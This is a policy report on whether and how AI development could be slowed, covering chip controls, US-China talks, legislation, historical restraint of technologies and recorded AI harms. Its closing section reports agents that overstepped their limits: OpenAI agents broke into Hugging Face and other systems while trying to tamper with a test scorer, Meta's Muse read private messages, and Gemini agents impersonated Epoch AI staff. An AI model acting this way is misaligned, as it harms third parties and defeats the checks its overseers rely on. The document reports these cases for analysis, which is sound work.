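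Rendall and colleagues think the plan takes several things for granted. It assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the United States could then frighten China into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable consequences. It also assumes that an American monopoly would not tempt a would-be dictator at home. And the American government would have to want to use its lead to work on safety. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has said the country must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. A government that takes this view is likely to use a longer lead to get further ahead.

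Opponents of racing go further and say that the race creates the danger it is supposed to prevent. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more, which then looks like proof that the threat was real. Officials also become willing to take risks they would otherwise refuse. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt that governments might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

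War is another risk, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may prefer to strike first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would start a war with a nuclear power over data centres, at least while politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. They worry more about a crisis in which one side could see the other's AI improving itself, and about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

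Some of this criticism claims too much. Arbel and Tokson expect that developers would balance speed and safety better without talk of a race with China. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with one another. Dropping the China argument would remove an excuse for weak regulation, but Congress would still have to pass stronger regulation.

### What a slowdown would have to control

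The chips that frontier AI needs are hard to copy and hide, unlike software. A few companies design them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A handful of governments could therefore limit how many chips exist and who gets them. Such limits would work badly against a country that learned to make its own chips, as China is trying to do.

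**Export controls** already use this bottleneck. Amodei credits them with much of the American lead and wants allied democracies to share chips freely among themselves while denying them to adversaries. If he is right, the controls could let the US slow down for a while without losing its lead. They cannot replace an agreement, because they slow China but leave American companies free to speed up. Arbel and Tokson point out that a shortage of chips also pushes Chinese labs to get more out of each one.

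Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one in another country. On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule meant to close this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also covers chips already installed, and data centres with such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

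The rule depends on companies knowing who their customers are. Suppliers must keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers' ownership, and must treat missing information as a warning sign. A company could try to avoid the rule by renting slightly less than the limit at each of several unconnected data centres, but training a single model across them would link them and bring them under the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that it had asked Congress for a new law to cover it. A data-centre company could use that history to challenge the rule in court.

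Smuggling is the older problem. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. The new rule requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Enforcement has been uneven. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) mentions reports that the department paused an investigation into suspected chip smuggling.

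Data centres are hard to hide. The largest ones draw as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment. Governments can also demand records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But governments can't tell from a photograph or an electricity bill whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, because a company that has paused training can keep every chip busy by serving customers.

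**Verifying** a promise to slow down would therefore require access to the building. Inspectors could compare the chips on site with the manufacturer's sales records. They could examine logs of what the chips had run, or repeat a small part of the recorded work to check that the logs were accurate. Permanent evaluators, like those Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, could interview staff. These methods would detect a large training run more easily than a small experiment, and they wouldn't work at a site the inspectors don't know about.

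Rendall and colleagues think the central question is whether states would accept so much monitoring. Anthropic did not let METR publish everything it had seen, even though METR is a friendly American non-profit. This monitoring would require China and the United States to admit each other's inspectors.

**More efficient algorithms** weaken every control on hardware over time. If a training run needs 24,000 chips today and better methods halve that number each year, the same run will need 750 chips in five years, which is the limit in the November rule. A fixed limit would then allow training runs it was written to prevent, so regulators would have to keep lowering it, and more and more ordinary businesses would fall under it. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run developers will be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

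Developers of **open-weight models** publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards. A slowdown could delay new models but would not remove the copies people already have. A lab that is behind can also build on a published model, as DeepSeek did with Llama.

Governments could therefore slow the largest training runs for some years if the main chip-producing countries cooperated. A permanent ban would be much harder to maintain, because a violator would need less equipment each year. People who want a pause thus have a reason to say what they would do with the time.

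### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi visited Washington for three days in late September 2026. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI at trade talks the week before. The two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry confirmed both and said it respected Trump's choice of the term "super intelligence", but did not adopt it.

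The announcement left out most of what would make the channel useful. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested some incidents that might count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

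Triolo also noted that neither government can pass on what it doesn't know. Both would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. An incident channel would not slow anyone down, but it could be a useful beginning, because a later agreement on pace would need the same reporting duties.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent listed ambitious aims, including shared methods for testing advanced models and a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. It covers how armies use AI, but does not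 limit how capable the models become. Bessent said it would not affect the competition.

McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The evidence up to early December supports him.

### The White House accord

Trump's main step at home is also voluntary, and he has encouraged the industry to police itself. In September 2026 he signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and left open the possibility of later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

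The accord did get most of the main American competitors to accept similar checks, which would be hard in a pure prisoner's dilemma. But none of the measures AP describes would limit the speed of development, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise risks only embarrassment. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they do what they do.

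### Laws that could slow development

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But the developer could keep training the model in California and sell it everywhere else. The Act gives companies a strong reason to take precautions, since few would want to lose access to the European market, but it does not limit how fast they develop new models.

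American states have concentrated on transparency laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, all of which Anthropic supported. Amodei says such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. He thinks transparency is no longer enough and wants the federal government to be able to block dangerous models, an idea he developed in his November principles. The states may act before Congress does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships, according to Lau and colleagues.

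In September, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in Congress, partly in response to Coxon's resignation (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Cruz's involvement is notable because he had said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with European-style rules. But the senators had almost no time left to pass a bill before the midterms.

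Democrats then won both houses. Proposals for the new Congress range from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this cannot wait until 2027.

Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and he has promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat voted in favour. Democrats are also divided over procedure. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because they want to protect their own authority.

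The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* welcomes the likely veto. The libertarian think tank objects that a government with wide powers to shut down models could use those powers against companies whose models produce content it dislikes. It would accept a narrow power that had a clear threshold for catastrophic risk and required a judge's approval. This is a serious objection to a badly written law, but a judge can only rule on a danger that somebody has noticed in time, and a slowdown is meant for dangers that nobody yet knows how to detect.

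Tighter chip controls have a better chance. Members of both parties were pushing to add them to the annual defence bill in December, after a spying scandal involving Nvidia. People who want to win the race and people who want more caution both have reason to support them.

Voters may slow AI more directly than Congress does. In November they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, mostly in places where people worry about electricity, water and noise rather than extinction. These measures could limit how fast American companies add computing power, although the companies can build in other states or abroad.

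## Technologies that were restrained, and those that were not

Data centres now face local opposition, which has helped to stop a technology before. In 1964 a Californian utility cancelled a nuclear power station at Bodega Bay after residents objected to a reactor beside the San Andreas fault, and campaigns like theirs later grew into a national movement. Many people still believe that nobody can hold back a useful technology for long, whatever voters and governments want. If they are right, a slowdown could change little except who builds advanced AI first.

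### How people collected the cases

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) challenged this belief when even people who feared AI mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it. She wrote that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and listed valuable ones that people have slowed or avoided out of caution, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and a good deal of medicine. She noted that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

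Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people suppose, even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, then looked for more cases in which somebody gave up substantial value because of harm to others. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing, then picked promising ones to study. They have investigated three in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

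A search like this can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works, because nobody counted the failures. The same list of 20 successes could come from 25 attempts, which would be very encouraging, or from 2,000, which would not.

In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that lists of restrained technologies are too short because people forget the weapons that were never built, such as Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. But Maas's own list also includes projects that were abandoned because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, which are weak evidence of whether people can give up a technology because it is dangerous.

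### Two cases from biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. They had no legal power to stop anyone, but the pause held for seven months. In February 1975, 140 researchers met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California to draft safety guidelines, as a journalist who was there recalls in *DNA scientists once halted their own apocalyptic research* (2023). The guidelines matched precautions to the risk of each experiment and allowed most of the work to restart.

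The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued binding rules for its grant holders in 1976 and gradually relaxed them when the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. The pause was narrow and short, and the scientists who agreed to it mostly knew one another. They risked losing a few months in a race for scientific credit, while an AI company that paused would risk losing customers and investors. Thorsteinson, who started a university group on AI safety, doubts that a voluntary moratorium would work for AI.

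Human reproductive cloning has been off limits for much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Dozens of countries then banned cloning people, although the United States never passed a federal ban and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018, so technical difficulty is probably not the only obstacle.

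In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison, even though his work had put China ahead. Grace takes such cases as evidence that countries with very different cultures can arrive at similar limits without a treaty. But these countries had little reason to do otherwise. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 cloning attempts, so the danger to a child was obvious, and a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit.

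### Weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969. Three years later the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It took effect in 1975 without any system of inspection.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly under the cover of a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the deception from a defector in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The Soviet Union had violated the treaty for most of two decades while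 the United States complied with it. The treaty still helped to make these weapons disreputable. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that no country openly has a biological weapons programme today.

Nuclear tests were much harder to hide. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, which caused an international outcry. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They moved their tests underground and kept building warheads. AI Impacts thinks test bans probably helped to keep bombs from getting bigger, since the most powerful nuclear explosion took place in 1961. But more accurate missiles had also made enormous bombs less useful.

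Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons give a better estimate of how often restraint succeeds than any list of different technologies, because historians know roughly how many countries considered or pursued a bomb. Maas reports that countries undertook or considered about 31 to 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so 71 to 76 percent of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. This overstates what restraint achieved, because some of those countries never got beyond considering a bomb. Others gave up because the United States promised to defend them or threatened to withdraw its support, and nobody could offer the two leading AI powers a similar bargain.

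The rate also matters less if the danger comes from the first builder. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, but one company with superintelligent AI that nobody could control would be enough to cause a disaster.

### Nuclear power

Some countries gave up nuclear power by political decision. Italians voted against it in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy soon closed its remaining reactors. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut its last three reactors in 2023.

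The United States never banned nuclear power, but regulators kept adding safety requirements, which made construction about ten times as expensive, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. No American reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. The government had predicted in 1973 that reactors would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share never rose much above 20 percent.

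This restraint reinforced itself. Technologies usually get cheaper as builders gain experience, and nuclear power did too until about 1970. When countries built fewer plants, engineers learned less and costs stayed high, which gave utilities another reason not to build. AI Impacts adds that countries still building reactors mostly use design types more than 50 years old.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the gains that countries gave up at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, mainly because the alternatives pollute the air. But no single company could have collected most of that value. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting strong temptation, and it expects AI companies to capture much more of the value they create.

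### A failure: encryption

American law in the early 1990s treated strong encryption software as a munition, which nobody could export without a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case without charging him. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper Chip, a device that would encrypt phone calls but let officials unlock them with stored keys. Hardly anyone wanted to buy it, and the government gave up on it within a few years. In 2000 the government lifted most of the export restrictions on encryption.

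Controls failed because the software cost nothing to copy, one competent programmer could write it, and foreign companies would sell what American companies could not. Open-weight AI models are just as hard to recall, but training a new frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips.

### Where AI fits

The comparison below uses four features that should affect how easily people can hold a technology back. The entries are rough judgements.

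| Technology | Gain from breaking ranks | Who could build it | How visible the work was | Harm before restraint began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A few months' lead in research | Perhaps a hundred or so laboratories | Low | None |
| Human cloning | Small and decades away | Specialist laboratories in many countries | Low until a birth | Only in animals |
| Biological weapons | Small for countries with nuclear weapons | Dozens of countries | Very low | Yes, including Japanese attacks on China in the Second World War |
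| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Small, since tests could go underground | Four countries in 1963 | Very high | Yes, from fallout |
| Nuclear weapons | Large for a threatened country | A few dozen countries | Mixed: tests high, early work low | Yes, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year, thinly spread | Most industrial countries | Very high | In Italy and Germany, but not at Bodega Bay |
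| Encryption | Large for software companies and users | Anyone with a computer and the skill | Almost none | Little |
| Frontier AI | Very large and immediate | A handful of companies | Data centres high, the work inside them low | Some, but far short of catastrophe |

AI looks hardest to restrain on the first feature. Governments mostly kept to limits on a technology when they had little to gain by breaking them. When the gain was large, they slowed the technology's spread but didn't prevent it. Nuclear weapons are the closest match for AI's military stakes, but companies can also earn billions by selling access to AI, which was never true of nuclear weapons.

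AI's main advantage as a candidate for restraint is that it has few builders and chip suppliers, so an agreement would need few parties. Better algorithms could erode this advantage over time.

Some technologies are easier to monitor than others. A half-built reactor is unmistakable, AI Impacts notes, but the outside of a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. The Soviet programme shows what can happen when dangerous work fits inside ordinary buildings and nobody has a right to inspect them.

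Past harm helped keep several of these limits in place. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, still cite Chernobyl and Fukushima. Recombinant DNA is the exception, since scientists paused their research before anyone had been hurt, but they also gave up less than in the other cases. A long AI pause would mean giving up much more, and would be easier to defend after an accident than before one.

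Another difference is that the risk from nuclear power is roughly proportional to the number of stations, so a country that builds half as many removes about half the risk. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restraining AI as successfully as nuclear power would still be inadequate.

### Is AI too useful to stop?

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that nobody can change the course of technology. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, and say barriers can delay it but not divert it. As evidence, they cite inventions that several people made at once. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, and two men working an ocean apart discovered the modern method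 of smelting aluminium in 1886. They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

They argue that the standard counterexamples, nuclear power and cloning, don't settle the question. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and cloning has been feasible for only one human generation, which is too short to show whether people will resist it permanently. They say the real test is a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages and has no substitute, and they expect AI to offer such advantages in almost every part of the economy.

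Simultaneous invention shows that a technology rarely depends on one genius. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people decide not to build something, because nobody was trying to stop the telephone. Inventors can also overlook an opportunity for a long time. According to Maas, weavers worked for about five thousand years before someone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that nothing could refute the claim. If people abandon a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say that its advantages were not decisive, and if it arrives late, they can say it was coming anyway. He adds that today's AI boom depended on choices that made little commercial sense at the time, such as Google's decision to publish the transformer. Drago too has a commercial interest in this dispute, because he runs a company that wants AI to assist workers.

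The two sides disagree less on the practical question than their language suggests. Barnett and colleagues accept that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible, and deny only that humanity can give up a transformative one entirely. AI Impacts reports that Barnett had earlier argued that ever-tighter regulation under existing institutions might hold AI research back for 50 years, though he thought a 1,000-year pause would need something more drastic. Most of the global pauses AI Impacts studied have also lasted about 50 years. Hardly anyone who signed the July 2026 letter wants a delay of even five years. A person could therefore believe that superintelligence is inevitable in the long run and still support a slowdown now.

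Politicians may also feel less tempted than the argument assumes. AI Impacts points out that politicians have only been told that AI will make their country rich, and people have made similar promises about many other technologies.

### The presumption in favour of progress

Some people think it would be wrong to slow AI even if it were easy. New technology has made people richer and longer-lived, and some past restraints were serious mistakes. The feared recombinant bacteria never appeared, and the delay to strep A vaccines may have led to many deaths. AI Impacts explains that regulators err in this direction because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely for blocking something that would have gone well. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Governed* (Satell, 2026), the investor Marc Andreessen even implies that regulating AI is a form of murder, presumably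 because it would delay life-saving advances.

A gentler version compares the dangers of AI with the dangers of going without it. The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent. But he thought that without AI there was at least a 50 percent chance that within a century people would be dead or their societies in steep decline. AI Impacts finds the 50 percent figure far too high. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in a million from asteroids. Alexander was arguing against giving up AI for good, and he said that short, carefully designed pauses could help.

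The calculation gives a different result for a short delay. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is wildly optimistic. A one-year delay would then result in 60 million deaths, but it would save as many lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 10 percent might find such a reduction plausible, but a risk of 0.1 percent can't fall by that much. The calculation also assumes that people would use the extra year to make AI safer.

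So there is good reason to put the burden of proof on those who want to slow a technology down, particularly when society can repair any mistakes. That reason is weaker for a technology that might cause an unrecoverable disaster, because the good record of past technologies comes from a world that survived all of them.

### Does believing in inevitability make it true?

People who want a slowdown often reply that AI looks unstoppable partly because so many people say it is. That could happen in an assurance game, where expecting a race is enough to start one. Drago adds that Mechanize's essay ends with a recruitment notice, though recruits should be unnecessary if the technology is truly inevitable. This argument is weak because Barnett and colleagues openly say they want to make automation happen sooner, which is a reason to recruit even if automation is inevitable.

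The most direct evidence comes from US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, which *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses. Industry witnesses often suggested that AI's development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal said superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he dismissed a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen". The study concludes that a belief in inevitability led him to rule out laws that would slow AI. But he may just have been making a realistic forecast about Congress, and a transcript can't show what he would have supported if he had believed otherwise.

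There is better evidence that founders benefit from calling a technology inevitable. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* observes that venture capitalists want to hear that a technology is bound to succeed, so founders have a reason to say it whether or not they believe it. The belief also doesn't always make people passive. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds a strong sense of destiny both in Andreessen's writing and in that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. The institute responds to the catastrophe it predicts by demanding a global off-switch.

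Geoengineering offers an indirect test. Scientists had discussed cooling the planet since 1974, and AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth trillions of dollars a year. Yet most climate researchers avoided the subject because their colleagues disapproved, although no law prohibited studying it. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Researchers' expectations of one another had apparently held back the field. AI is a harder case because thousands of people have already built careers on it. Nobody seems to have tested whether engineers or politicians become less willing to restrain AI when they hear that it is inevitable.

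## Harms and incidents recorded so far

People have often accepted limits on a technology only after it hurt someone. AI has already hurt people, and both sides of the argument about slowing it down cite the record of harm. That record includes counts of reports, one side's allegations in lawsuits, and causal estimates. Only the causal estimates compare what happened with what would have happened without AI.

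### Jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, provides the best-known causal estimate of AI's effect on employment. It uses payroll records covering millions of American workers. After late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

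The economists compared workers within the same firms, so companies losing business cannot explain the gap. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. If they mainly stopped recruiting junior programmers, the figures would look much the same.

Other studies found little or no effect. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that it could see no overall disruption of the American labour market 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had not changed earnings or hours, ruling out average effects larger than 1 percent.

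These results can all be true. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent fall in their employment would remove about a quarter of a percent of all jobs, which would be hard to see in national figures. The Danish survey followed people who already had jobs, so it could easily miss people who were never hired.

### Fraud and fake intimate images

In its report on internet crime in 2025, the FBI counted about 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $900 million, or about 4 percent of all reported losses. The true number is probably higher, since victims often can't tell that a voice or face was synthetic. But some of the criminals would have cheated the same people without AI, so the count doesn't measure how much fraud AI has added.

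The cause of a fake image is easier to establish, because the image would not exist without the software that made it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

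The American clearing house for reports of child abuse images received more than a million reports related to AI in 2025. Bloomberg found that most came from Amazon, which had discovered the material in data it collected to train its models. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many such images people generated with AI.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Evidence about suicide and self-harm comes mainly from court cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies responsibility. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. No court will therefore decide in those cases whether a chatbot caused a death.

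OpenAI said in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have got help from the conversation. Nobody has a credible estimate of how many deaths chatbots have caused or prevented. In a four-week experiment with 981 people in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that heavier users ended up lonelier, but the participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

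### Cyberattacks that used AI

Most of the evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks comes from individual cases reported by the companies that detect them. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though the model invented some of its results. In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills who had used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 firewalls in at least 55 countries within about five weeks.

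Both reports identify real victims, but both companies sell AI and security services. Neither report shows how many attacks would have failed without AI. In all these cases, a person chose the target.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a target nobody had chosen. They were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, and OpenAI had loosened its usual safeguards to see what they could do. The AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, were supposed to work alone and offline. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found ways to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. It summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

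According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models. The agents also broke into an application on another cloud platform, Modal, and took over a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers.

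Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through monitoring that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company described it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July, linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and admitted its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings the company missed. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It had similar tools at the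 time but was not running them on these tests.

Investigators disagree somewhat about the motive. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out within four hours how to produce the correct answer to any task. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, the agents wrongly concluded that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool or tamper with it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

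METR and Redwood have better evidence of the agents' motive because they could read the agents' step-by-step reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from activity on its servers. But a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour. Their inquiry also covered only 7 to 13 July and relied on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the breach were among those 198. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and left. One paused after noting that the attack was probably unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO". METR and Redwood found deliberately falsified output in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, mostly obvious small tests aimed at the scorer. They rarely saw signs that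 an agent was trying to deceive people.

### Cases at other companies

At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). It too had been testing their hacking skills. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security firm Forescout explains that in some of that summer's incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but configuration errors had left an internet connection open. A model in that position could attack a real company while following its instructions.

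*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta became the third major developer to admit such a case in August. Later, Meta employees complained that the company's Muse assistant had read their private messages in the Signal app. One found out when Muse reminded them to answer a message. Drawing on Reuters' reporting, Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* says that more than 24 internal posts described Muse doing things nobody had requested. Meta called the access to Signal an isolated incident and blamed several of the other actions on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up.

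The case involving Google's Gemini came from an experiment by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which told agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the mathematics test. Nobody had told them to break in or impersonate anyone, but in three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up, along with 487 messages, some in the names of Epoch employees.

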